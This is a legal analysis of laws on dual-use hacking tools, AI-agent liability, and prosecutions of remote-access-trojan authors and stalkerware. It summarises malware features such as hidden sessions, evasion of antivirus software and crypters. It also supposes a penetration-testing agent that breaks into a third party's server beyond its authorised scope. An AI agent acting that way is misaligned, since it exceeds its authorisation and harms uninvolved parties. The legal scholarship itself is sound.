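The Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to outlaw unauthorised access to computers, interception of data, damage to data and serious disruption of a system. Article 6 also requires them to outlaw making, selling, importing, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of those offences. These acts are crimes only if the person acts intentionally and without right, and intends someone to use the program for such an offence.

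The Council of Europe, which sponsored the convention, explains in its official commentary why the drafters chose "primarily". They debated covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but guilt would then have been almost impossible to prove, since a defendant could point to a single innocent use. They also rejected covering every tool, because only intent would then have separated a criminal from a network administrator. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools on its own.

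The intent requirement protects people who handle tools designed for crime for legitimate reasons. An antivirus company collects viruses, but it doesn't intend anyone to commit a crime with them. Article 6 also states that it doesn't impose liability for purposes such as authorised testing. But because prosecutors must prove both design and intent, guilty people can also escape conviction. A thief who downloads an ordinary network scanner to rob a bank has the intent, but the scanner wasn't designed primarily for crime.

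The convention lets members criminalize possession only when a person has several such tools. The commentary says the number "goes directly to proving criminal intent", which seems doubtful, since a virus researcher may have thousands of samples and a thief may need only one program. Members can also opt out of most of Article 6, but they must still outlaw selling or distributing other people's passwords and access codes for use in an attack.

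The United Nations cybercrime convention, which countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, keeps this structure. Its Article 11 uses the 2001 wording, covering programs "designed or adapted primarily" for an attack. It requires the same further intent, exempts authorised testing, and lists obtaining a tool among the forbidden acts. The treaty needs forty ratifications to take effect. By March 2026 it had 74 signatories, but only Qatar had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

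### The British offences without a design test

Parliament added section 3A to the UK's Computer Misuse Act in 2006. The current text, published as *Computer misuse offences*, contains three offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, intending it to be used to commit or assist a computer offence
- supplying or offering an article, believing that it is likely to be used in that way
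- obtaining an article, intending to use it in that way or to have it supplied for such use

An "article" includes any program or data. The section doesn't require the article to be designed for a particular purpose, so guilt depends entirely on the person. This closes the gap in the Budapest wording, because a thief who downloads an ordinary scanner to rob a bank is guilty of obtaining it.

The offence of supplying an article that is "likely" to be misused causes the most trouble for toolmakers. The act doesn't define the word, and the answer depends on what one counts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users of a password-testing program is a criminal, and the maker distributes 10,000 copies. Any one copy is very unlikely to be used in a crime. But if the users are independent, the probability that at least one copy is misused is

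$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

On the second reading, almost every maker of a popular security tool would be supplying something likely to help a criminal. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for England and Wales, avoids this result. It tells prosecutors to consider the tool's functions and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending the tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is better evidence of innocence than posting it openly. To be guilty, the supplier must believe that misuse is likely, not just suspect it.

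Under the guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether someone developed the tool solely for computer crime, whether it sells widely through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and how widely it is installed. The guidance therefore brings back a test of the tool itself, which Parliament left out. It also favours established products, because a researcher who has just finished a tool can't show a large installed base.

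A case is easier to decide when the accused has also carried out attacks, because the court doesn't need to infer what the tools were for from their design. Lewys Martin, one of the guidance's examples, pleaded guilty under section 3A and also to offences that included attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police.

### What "purpose" means in German law

In Germany, the offence also depends on the program's purpose, but the wording is different. Section 202c of the criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was originally one year and is now two, as lexmea's *§ 202c StGB* shows. The section omits the word "primarily", and the government's explanation of the bill said that crime need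 not be a program's only purpose. Security professionals feared that the law covered most of the tools they used.

Three people challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One ran a penetration-testing company, another used versions of Linux with security tools, and the third was a Berlin professor who taught students to use programs such as the port scanner Nmap. The professor also put the programs on a public website and assumed that a small proportion of the students misused them.

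The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, supported the complaint. In the club's opinion for the court, *Stellungnahme anläßlich der Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen den § 202c StGB*, Kurz, Lindner and colleagues (2008) argue that technical analysis can never determine a program's purpose. Ordinary operating systems find other machines on a home network by scanning ports the same way an attacker's program does, and companies' network-management software scans so often that it sets off intrusion alarms. They add that if analysis could reveal a program's purpose, perfect antivirus programs would already exist.

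The port scanner is a good example, but the lack of a perfect virus detector doesn't mean that every program's purpose is hidden.

In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear the complaints because the law didn't threaten the complainants' work. The court distinguished purpose from suitability. A purpose is something a person intends, so the law doesn't cover a program merely because it is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. Someone must have developed or modified it intending to use it for one of the listed offences.

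The intention must also be outwardly visible. The court suggested that evidence of it might be found in the program itself, or in advertising and sales practices clearly aimed at illegal use. American prosecutors have used similar evidence to convict developers of remote administration tools. Without this requirement, the law could treat two identical scanners differently because of what their programmers privately hoped. But the requirement also means that the test misses a programmer who plans a robbery and leaves no trace of the plan in the software or its advertising. The court left the criminal courts to decide what counts as outward evidence.

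Nmap therefore fell outside the law. The penetration tester's case was harder because the company also downloaded malware from anonymous hacker forums, and the court accepted that this malware was probably written to commit crimes. But the company wasn't preparing an offence, since its clients had agreed to the tests. The court added that keeping full records of procedures and each client's permission would further reduce the risk of prosecution.

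The mental test is fairly easy to meet once a program qualifies. The court adopted the view of most commentators that a person needs only to expect that someone will use the program for crime and to accept that outcome, which German lawyers call conditional intent. A tester who uploads malware to an open forum could easily be guilty even if the tester's own work is lawful. The court didn't decide whether the professor had accepted the students' misuse, because the law didn't cover the teaching tools anyway.

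General-purpose AI models fit this test as poorly as they fit the phrase "specially designed" in the export rules. A criminal who gives a model a list of targets and instructions to rob them makes the purpose clear. But those instructions may be ordinary sentences in a text file, and section 202c covers computer programs.

### A design test for secret listening devices

American law contains a stronger design test, though only for one kind of harm. Section 2512 of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1968, bans making, selling, possessing or advertising devices in interstate commerce if their design makes them "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The accused must know this or have reason to know it, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused wanted anyone to commit a crime.

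The Senate report on the bill gave examples that included a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and microphones hidden in cuff links, fountain pens and staplers. The report acknowledged that such devices might have innocent uses but supported banning them anyway. These examples are easy to judge because the design reveals so much about the purpose. A microphone records equally well without an olive around it, so the olive's main function is to stop other people from noticing the device. In statistical terms, disguise has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more common among devices made for secret listening than among devices made for other purposes.

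StealthGenie, a phone spyware app sold by Hammad Akbar, recorded calls and copied messages without the phone's user noticing. A buyer needed the victim's phone for a few minutes to install it. According to the indictment, most of the customers projected in the business plan were people who suspected a partner of cheating. Akbar pleaded guilty in a federal court in Virginia in 2014 to selling and advertising an interception device, and paid a $500,000 fine. In January 2026 Bryan Fleming, who made the monitoring program pcTattletale, also pleaded guilty to charges over selling and advertising surveillance software.

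When defendants plead guilty, judges don't have to decide how secretive an app's design must be to break the law. A 2016 civil case, *Luis v. Zang*, went a little further. A man sued the maker of WebWatcher, a computer-monitoring program, after a woman's husband used it to read messages the man had sent her. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed it to proceed. The appeals court had to assume that the man's account was true, so it didn't decide whether WebWatcher broke the law.

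The test works fairly well for spyware because the harm depends on the suspicious feature, concealment. A seller could avoid the ban by making the software display a permanent warning on the phone, but the victim would then know about the surveillance. The law is weaker against programs that copy messages already stored on a phone, because American courts generally define interception as capturing a message while it is being sent.

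It's hard to find an equivalent feature for agents that break into networks. Even hiding doesn't separate harmful agents from helpful ones, because a penetration tester's agent also has to hide if the client wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack.

### One leaked agent under five laws

Suppose a company sells its autonomous penetration-testing agent to a security firm and advertises it only for authorised tests. An employee of the firm then posts a copy on an open forum to embarrass the firm, expecting that criminals will download it. A thief does so, intending to break into a hospital.

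The table covers only the tool offences. A treaty doesn't itself make anyone guilty, so the entries would apply in a country that adopted the wording of the two treaties unchanged.

| Law | Company's sale | Employee's leak | Thief's download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | No offence | No offence, because the agent's main design purpose is testing | No offence until the thief adapts the agent primarily for crime |
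| UK, section 3A | No offence unless the company believes misuse is likely | Offence, because the employee believes misuse is likely | Offence, because the thief intends to misuse it |
| Germany, section 202c | No offence | Probably no offence, because the agent is dual-use | No offence until the thief modifies it for crime |
| UN convention, Article 11 | No offence | No offence, for the same reason as under Budapest | No offence until the thief adapts it |
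| US, section 2512 | No offence unless its design makes it primarily useful for secret interception | Same | Same |

The agent's functions are the same in all three columns. Only British law treats the company differently from the employee and the thief, because it is the only one of the five under which liability depends on what each person believed or intended, regardless of the agent's design. The thief will commit a separate offence under any of these legal systems by breaking into the hospital, but by then the tool offence has failed to prevent the break-in.

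The result under Budapest and German law would change if the thief removed a built-in check for the client's permission and sold the altered copy to other criminals. The alteration would be good evidence that the thief had adapted the agent for crime. Many agents have no such check, though, so a criminal only needs to type a different address.

In the United States, section 2512 would also cover the original sale if the company's product were mainly a tool for secretly reading messages, even if the buyer were a security firm with honest plans. Its exceptions cover communications companies, government bodies and people working under contract for them, but there is no general exception for authorised testing.

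### Researchers' fears and prosecutors' answers

Many security professionals object that these laws discourage useful work even when nobody is prosecuted. British researchers made this complaint soon after section 3A passed. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports their concern that the section could affect many valuable tools used to study malware.

Kurz and colleagues give the example of a bug in Debian Linux that experts discovered in May 2008. For almost two years, the bug had limited cryptographic keys to 32,768 possibilities, when there should have been an enormous number. Debian's suppliers gave users a list of all the weak keys so that they could check and replace their own, but anyone with the list could also use it to break into other people's computers. Kurz and colleagues argue that users couldn't prove they had the list only to protect themselves.

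The Constitutional Court's later decision doesn't fully resolve this. Its narrow reading of "purpose" applies to programs, but section 202c covers passwords and security codes in a separate clause without that word. A Debian user would have to rely on the fact that checking one's own keys isn't preparing a crime. That should be a good defence at trial, but it may not stop the police from seizing their computer first.

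Officials generally reply that the intent requirement protects honest people. The British guidance and the German court's advice on records both rely on this. In 2024 the German justice ministry proposed softening the laws on access to data because it feared that criminal law was deterring work that benefits society. Kipker notes in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft left section 202c unchanged. According to heise online's *CCC*, Marco Buschmann, then the justice minister, saw no need to amend it because he thought ethical hackers would lack the necessary intent once the other changes took effect. The Chaos Computer Club thought this was not enough.

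I think the reply is right about most convictions, but it doesn't address the uncertainty researchers face when deciding whether to publish a tool. A prosecutor may judge their state of mind a year later. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argues that only a change in British law can give researchers enough confidence. Guidance can also change without a vote in Parliament.

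There is little evidence of how much work the laws have prevented, and most of it comes from people who want them changed. Reformers often mention a German case in which a court convicted a programmer who had found a security flaw at the company Modern Solution. That conviction was under section 202a, which covers access to data, so it doesn't show that courts are convicting researchers merely for possessing tools.

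Reform has been slow. Germany's current governing parties promised legal certainty for security research in their coalition agreement, and the head of the country's cybersecurity agency has called for researchers to be protected from prosecution, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. But in August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society, was still lobbying for change. In its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), the society complains that section 202c makes it hard for researchers to show that their actions are legitimate.

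In December 2025, the British security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Its value to toolmakers would depend on whether it covered supplying software as well as accessing computers. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research covers only access. The definition in the CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* covers "accessing a computer" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, but doesn't mention selling the tool to somebody else.

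### When the tool chooses its own steps

These laws assume that a person uses a tool to commit an offence. With an agent, the person may choose only the goal, while the software decides which computers to contact and how. The Ninth Circuit had a chance to consider this difference in the American dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, although the assistant in that case only shopped for its users.

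*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains why the court concluded in August 2026 that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" gains access without authorisation. To interpret "whoever", the judges cited a dictionary and a definition in federal firearms law that lists individuals and various kinds of organisation. They wrote that, however advanced the assistant was, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

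The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminally liable for using shopping agents. The Budapest Convention's drafters had considered a simpler case, comparison-shopping bots. In its commentary on computer fraud, the Council of Europe says the convention isn't intended to criminalise these bots, even if a website hasn't authorised them.

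The judges limited the ruling to this assistant, which "cannot operate wholly independently", according to a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), so the ruling does not establish that AI agents in general are tools. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, thinks the decision gives courts reason to examine what a provider does for its users. A provider could do enough that it, rather than the user, becomes the one accessing the website, but nobody has yet defined that point.

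Calling the agent a tool simplifies one common case. If a thief tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers, the court can treat the break-in as the thief's act, even if the agent chose the method. A June 2026 presidential order takes the same approach. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to unlawfully access data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

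California has barred the opposite excuse, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't raise this defence when sued over harm the system allegedly caused. Baker McKenzie explains that they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether the injured person was partly at fault.

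The California law governs claims for compensation, so it doesn't create a crime. It only prevents a defendant from arguing that its own conduct didn't cause the harm because the agent acted independently. Someone harmed by an agent still has to prove a recognised claim, such as negligence or a defective product.

### Harm that nobody intended

In the earlier example, a manufacturer's penetration-testing agent also broke into a supplier's server. Suppose it used a password that worked on both networks and copied the supplier's files, and that neither the manufacturer nor the agent's developer wanted this or knew about it.

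A British prosecutor would have great difficulty charging anyone. Unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The Crown Prosecution Service says that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unreasonable risk, isn't enough. Under section 3, on impairing computers, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised. Every offence in the Budapest Convention also requires intention, although each country decides what intention means.

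The tool offences don't fill the gap. If a developer's tests showed that its agent strays into somebody else's system once in every 50 runs, the developer would have good reason to think that a customer's agent will eventually do so. But section 3A requires a belief that the article is likely to be used to commit or assist *an offence*. A customer without a guilty mind commits no offence, so the developer falls outside section 3A even if it is nearly certain that the harm will occur.

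The American design test, in section 2512, comes a little closer to covering the developer, because it can be enough to have reason to know what a device's design makes it primarily useful for. It still wouldn't apply, because an agent that does its job properly in 49 runs out of 50 isn't primarily useful for what it does in the remaining run, and the section covers only secret interception.

If the manufacturer learns that the agent broke into the supplier's server and runs it again unchanged, a German prosecutor might argue that the manufacturer now expects another break-in and accepts it. The German court warned, however, that conditional intent needs concrete evidence of acceptance, so a manager who sincerely trusted that the agent wouldn't stray again might be careless without being guilty. An English prosecutor would have a harder task, because knowing that an agent sometimes strays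 is different from intending it to enter a particular system without permission.

A legislature could make it a crime to deploy an agent recklessly, even without intent to break into a computer. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the deployer knew of a serious risk and unreasonably took it. The developer's record of one stray run in 50 would be strong evidence if the deployer had seen it. But this rule might discourage companies from testing their agents thoroughly or reading the results, because prosecutors could use what they learned. A negligence rule would avoid this problem because liability would depend on what a careful company would have found out, but it would also punish people who never noticed the danger.

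Civil law already works roughly this way. The supplier could sue the manufacturer or the developer for failing to take reasonable care, and in California neither could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The supplier would still have to show which agent entered its server and what precautions a careful company would have taken.

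## Remote administration tools and the trials of their authors

Remote administration tools (RATs) let someone operate a computer from a distance, and American prosecutors have several times had to prove what a RAT's author intended. A help desk uses a RAT to repair an employee's laptop, while a blackmailer can use one to watch a stranger through a webcam. Security companies call a RAT installed without the owner's consent a remote access trojan, also abbreviated RAT. Apart from the ban on secret listening devices, American law has no general offence of making hacking tools. Prosecutors have therefore charged RAT authors with helping, or conspiring with, customers who broke into computers.

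### Help-desk software and criminal RATs

The table compares a typical help-desk product with the RATs in these cases.

| Function | Help-desk product | Criminal RAT | Honest use for the criminal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control | Technician sees and operates the screen, usually with a visible notice | The same, sometimes in a session the victim can't see | Repairing a machine without interrupting the person using it |
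| File transfer | Both directions | Both directions | The same as for a help desk |
| Unattended start | Starts with the computer so that a technician can connect at night | The same, and may restart if anyone closes it | Looking after servers and shop tills |
| Installation | An administrator can install it on many machines without prompts | Installs without notice and then hides | Tracing stolen laptops |
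| Passwords | Resets a forgotten password | Copies saved passwords | Recovering one's own passwords, forensic work |
| Keystrokes | Seldom records them | Records them | Monitoring children or staff where the law allows it |
| Webcam | Video call that the user accepts | Switches on silently | Photographing a laptop thief |
| Antivirus | Works alongside it | Evades or disables it | Penetration testing |
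| Borrowed computing power | None | Mines cryptocurrency or floods websites with traffic | Hard to find one in a remote-control product |

Screen control, file transfer and unattended start are nearly identical in legitimate remote administration tools and in those built for hacking. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* notes that NanoCore, a RAT whose author later went to prison, shared some functions with GoToMyPC, a mainstream commercial product.

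Most of the other differences concern whether the person at the keyboard knows what is happening. Imminent Monitor, an Australian RAT, offered a remote desktop session hidden from the victim, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It could also mark its own file as hidden and disable the Windows Task Manager, which lists running programs. A second program monitored the first in case it crashed or someone closed it. Antivirus products protect themselves similarly because malware tries to shut them down.

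Even software that secretly takes webcam photographs has had a legitimate use. The Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students laptops with anti-theft software that could photograph whoever was using a missing machine. In 2010 a family sued because the software had photographed their son at home, and the district paid $610,000 to settle that case and a similar one. The district owned the laptops and had a plausible reason to trace them, but the students and their parents had not agreed to photographs in a bedroom.

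A few functions are much harder to defend. Unit 42 calls Imminent Monitor's cryptocurrency miner "hardly the feature of a legitimate remote access tool". An administrator has no reason to look for a miner in help-desk software, even though people may mine on their own computers. Blackshades, another RAT, had "spreaders" that could send a malicious link to a victim's contacts in messages that appeared to come from the victim. An employer can't give permission for this on behalf of an employee's friends, although companies do send their own staff fake messages to test them.

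Such features have high likelihood ratios, but a seller can leave them out and let customers add them. NanoCore accepted plug-ins, and Cluley notes in *NanoCore's author didn't hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway* that modules written by other people could add ransomware and the ability to flood websites. Neither function would have appeared in a list of what Huddleston sold.

### The case against NanoCore's author

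Taylor Huddleston began writing NanoCore, a remote administration tool (RAT), in late 2012. For $25, it let a buyer watch a Windows computer's screen, open its files, log keystrokes, download saved passwords and turn on the webcam. Huddleston told The Daily Beast that he had hoped to sell it to school technicians with small budgets, technical support firms, server farms and worried parents. Anthony Kasza, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, found this plausible but noted that RAT authors commonly make the same claim. "Features of RATs are not inherently malicious or benign," Kasza said, adding that it came down to intent.

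Huddleston announced the first version in January 2013 on HackForums, a site with over three million registered users. The forum had threads about Pokémon and investment as well as boards where beginners discussed breaking into computers. He had been a member since 2009 and said he chose the site because people there knew him and had helped him learn to program.

By his own account, Huddleston then spent years trying to stop his customers from misusing NanoCore. He told them not to use words like "slave" and "infect". When he saw evidence that a buyer was hacking people, he disabled that buyer's copy through Net Seal, a licensing program he had also written. He made NanoCore's control panel display the licence number so that he could identify misusers from the tutorials they posted on YouTube. Later he removed keystroke logging and password theft. A customer objected that without them the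 program was no longer what RAT buyers were looking for. School technicians would probably have missed those features much less, so the complaint is good evidence of who was buying NanoCore. Removing the features is evidence in Huddleston's favour, since an honest author would have done the same.

Some customers broke the licensing and gave NanoCore away. Symantec, an antivirus company, noticed that attacks rose sharply each time a new pirated version appeared. In 2015 Huddleston handed the sales side to another HackForums member in return for 60% of each sale, and at the end of that year he sold the rest for $5,000. The FBI searched his house in December 2016 and arrested him two months later.

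KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, presented the government's side. According to the indictment, Huddleston received over 25,000 PayPal payments from Net Seal customers. One customer, Zachary Shames, made at least 1,000 payments. He was a student who sold a keystroke logger called Limitless, which more than 3,000 people used to get into over 16,000 computers. Allison Nixon of the security firm Flashpoint argued that Net Seal's power to disable a copy was part of a payment system that protected sellers from piracy and from buyers who reclaimed their money. The same function could therefore guard against criminals or help them.

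Huddleston suspected that the FBI had hoped to find private chats proving that he colluded with hackers, had found none, and had charged him anyway. But prosecutors were already citing group chats that they had not made public. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that he maintained his defence until prosecutors produced Skype logs in which he routinely helped buyers work out how to compromise computers secretly. If so, his public warnings to customers meant much less than they seemed to.

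On 25 July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017) reports that he admitted intending people to use his products maliciously. He also agreed that he "acted with the purpose of furthering these unauthorized computer intrusions", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018).

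His lawyers described the offence more mildly at sentencing, writing that he broke the law by marketing NanoCore on a site whose users "would likely use the programs for malicious purposes". Believing that about customers could be enough for the British offence of supplying a tool. Aiding and abetting in America generally requires an intention to help the crime succeed, and Huddleston had admitted that intention in his plea. His lawyers asked for no more than six months, but in February 2018 the judge sentenced him to 33 months.

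The harm is hard to measure. In 2017 the Justice Department said that NanoCore's users had infected or tried to infect tens of thousands of computers. At sentencing the figure was over 100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018). Neither statement separates successful infections from attempts, or Huddleston's paying customers from people with pirated copies, whom he couldn't disconnect.

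### LuminosityLink and its volunteers

Colton Grubbs, a programmer in Kentucky, also described his RAT, LuminosityLink, as a tool for system administrators. His *Plea Agreement* (2018) is more detailed than the NanoCore press releases because it lists the facts he admitted. He sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 to over 6,000 customers, through his own website and a section of HackForums called "Hacking Tools and Programs". His marketing emphasised that it could install itself without notification, record keystrokes, steal passwords, watch people through their cameras, mine cryptocurrency and stop antivirus software from removing it. The agreement calls all the advertised features malicious, including the ability to view and download a computer's files, an ability help desks also need.

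The agreement's account of what Grubbs did after the sale is more damaging. In public posts he told customers what else they needed to avoid detection, such as crypters, which scramble a program so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it. In private messages he knowingly answered questions about controlling victims' computers without permission. He also organised a "Volunteer Support Team" of at least nineteen HackForums users and monitored their group chat. He admitted knowing that many customers needed the team's help to break into computers.

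When PayPal banned Grubbs for selling malware, he arranged for another user to collect the money. Just before the FBI searched his apartment in July 2017, he hid a phone and a debit card and removed the hard drives from his computer. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to access computers without authorisation, conspiring to launder money, and removing property to prevent its seizure.

In *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum*, Grubbs's lawyer cited the defendant's youth and remorse and didn't try to defend LuminosityLink as neutral. The lawyer explained that Grubbs began coding parts of the program at 13 and was selling it by 16, conceded that he deserved prison, and asked for 24 months. Grubbs received 30 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*.

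### Two larger RAT businesses

Blackshades reached far more computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of "Blackshades" Malware That Enabled Users Around The World* says several thousand buyers in more than 100 countries used it to infect over half a million machines. Alex Yücel, who owned the business, paid employees to advertise the program and help customers. Judges also jailed some customers. Marlen Rappa, who spied on people through their webcams, got a year and a day, and Kyle Fedorek, who stole account information from more than 400 victims, got two years.

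Australian prosecutors could use an offence aimed at toolmakers. The charges against the alleged author of the RAT Imminent Monitor, who was 15 when he allegedly created it, include producing and supplying data with intent to commit a computer offence (ACCCE, 2022). Police said that buying the RAT was not a crime but that installing it on someone's computer without their consent was.

| RAT | Notable features | Marketing | Customer support | Outcome for the author |
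|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoCore | Keystroke logging, password theft, silent webcam, plug-ins | HackForums, with public warnings against crime | Skype advice on secret break-ins | Guilty plea, 33 months |
| LuminosityLink | Installation without notice, resistance to antivirus, mining | Own website and HackForums, supposedly for administrators | At least nineteen volunteers | Guilty plea, 30 months |
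| Blackshades | Silent webcam, spreaders, flooding of websites | Hacker forums, as several hacking tools in one | Paid staff | Guilty plea by Yücel, 57 months |
| Imminent Monitor | Hidden desktop, silent webcam, mining | A hacking forum, police allege | Author ran it from 2013 to 2019, police allege | Charged in July 2022 |

### What persuaded the authors to plead guilty

Huddleston, Grubbs and Yücel all pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed a RAT's features against its author's explanation of them. The cases give other programmers little guidance on what is legal, but they do show what kinds of evidence prosecutors collected, some much stronger than others.

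KrebsOnSecurity argues that where people sell a program reveals a lot about who they expect to buy it, and Huddleston's indictment mentions HackForums eight times. The place of sale is only suggestive, though, because Huddleston had an innocent reason to use the site and many of its members were there to talk about games. Advertising is better evidence because the seller chooses the words. A promise that victims won't notice the program shows that the seller has at least considered its use against them.

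Customer support connects an author to particular crimes. If a buyer writes that he wants to get into his former girlfriend's laptop without her noticing, and the author explains how, the author can no longer blame the misuse on the buyer alone. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, didn't read the case against Huddleston as making it illegal to sell RATs. He said such cases were "extraordinarily fact-specific" and depended on who knew what, and when.

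An official who reviewed NanoCore's design in 2012 would have had a list of functions and Huddleston's hope of selling to schools, but none of this evidence. The chats appeared after customers started asking for help, and investigators usually need a search warrant to read them. An author who wants criminals to buy a RAT but never says so, advertises it blandly and ignores questions may never create such evidence.

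### The argument about programmers' liability

Huddleston's first lawyer, Travis Morrissey, compared the case to blaming a handgun manufacturer for a robbery. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argued more carefully that makers of dual-use technology don't usually face criminal liability without "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use". He worried that prosecutors might charge authors in place of anonymous users they can't find. Even if prosecutors never charged a large company, developers couldn't be sure of that and might avoid useful work.

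Techdirt's *FBI Arrests Creator Of Remote Access Tool* objected that the indictment treated Net Seal as evidence of criminal intent although Huddleston had used it to cut off hackers. That objection was reasonable in early 2017. The Skype logs weakened it considerably, but they didn't resolve Grimmelmann's concern about authors who have given no such help. A guilty plea also doesn't prove that the government would have won at trial. Huddleston faced up to ten years in prison and the loss of a $60,000 house, and Rumold had thought the government might have difficulty prosecuting such a sympathetic defendant.

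Huddleston also complained of a double standard, because criminals had long misused TeamViewer and VNC, two well-known remote-control products, and the FBI had not raided the companies behind them. Nixon replied that an honest customer would be foolish to buy a RAT on HackForums, because some authors take over the machines that run their software. Blackshades contained a backdoor for that purpose. This is a good reason to doubt that many honest people bought such programs. But like the British guidance for prosecutors, Nixon's argument favours established companies, since a lone programmer with a good product may have nowhere respectable to sell it at first.

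### Who buys and runs these programs

The Imminent Monitor investigation produced unusually direct evidence about who bought the tool. Police traced more than 14,500 buyers in 128 countries, including 201 in Australia. They checked the 98 Australians who had paid through PayPal against court records. Fourteen were respondents to domestic violence orders, and eleven of those had bought the tool while the order was active or within two years of its issue.

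The Australian Federal Police called this proportion statistically high but gave no rate for the general population. The count also excludes the 103 Australian buyers who weren't in the PayPal group. Domestic violence orders alone don't prove which buyers used the RAT on a partner or which were innocent. Still, a remote-support company would be alarmed to find the same proportion among its customers, and examining the software's functions could not have revealed it.

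In an earlier study, *To Catch a Ratter*, Brown Farinholt and colleagues (2017) collected 19,109 samples of DarkComet, a popular RAT used in attacks. They ran as many as they could on decoy computers in two experiments of several weeks each, and recorded 2,747 sessions in which a person took control. Operators frequently opened the remote desktop, tried to capture video, sound and keystrokes, and looked for files and passwords. Technicians do several of these things too. Because the samples came from malware collections, the study shows how criminals behave but not what fraction of DarkComet's users were criminals.

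### Ordinary apps that track partners

Many people who spy on a partner don't need a RAT. In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) started with searches an abuser might type, followed the search engines' suggestions to find more, and collected the resulting apps and web pages. They then used machine learning to identify apps that someone could use to monitor a partner. Of the several hundred they found, dozens were openly spyware, but most were dual-use apps for purposes such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child.

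The antivirus and anti-spyware products that the researchers tested consistently failed to identify the dual-use apps as a threat. This is unsurprising, because an app that shares a phone's location works the same way whether the phone's owner has agreed to it or doesn't know it is there. A scanner that flagged every such app would alarm many families that had agreed to use one. It could usefully tell the phone's owner that an app is sharing the location and ask whether they knew.

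The researchers also wrote to some developers' support desks, posing as a woman who wanted to track her husband without his knowledge. Most replies were helpful, and only one warned that the tracking might be illegal. As with LuminosityLink, the support replies showed a willingness to help with covert tracking that the app's functions didn't show.

Those findings are now eight years old. Google has since required monitoring apps in its store to show a permanent notice, and has limited them to uses such as parents watching children and companies managing staff phones. Google can check for the notice without judging an app's purpose. Scanners have also improved. When the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives tried Android security products on stalkerware in 2025, the best found every sample, but the weakest found only about half. Those samples were apps made for covert surveillance, so the test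 doesn't show that scanners can now recognise a misused family locator.

### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Professional attack tools raise the same difficulty even when the vendor behaves well. Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 for security testers who imitate determined intruders. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised computer, disguises its traffic and waits for commands. Judged by its functions alone, Cobalt Strike is at least as alarming as NanoCore. Fortra, which now owns it, checks prospective customers before selling them a licence.

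Criminals mostly got around these checks by using stolen or cracked copies, often of older versions. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, to disrupt the servers behind such copies. Microsoft's announcement, *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, linked the cracked software to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

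The companies relied partly on copyright, which made their task easier than that of Huddleston's prosecutors. To show infringement, they had to prove that a copy was unlicensed, regardless of what its operator meant to do with it. Copyright would therefore also block an honest tester who used a pirated copy, and it would not stop a criminal who had tricked Fortra into selling a licence. It was still a useful substitute for purpose because few testing firms use pirated software and few ransomware gangs buy licences.

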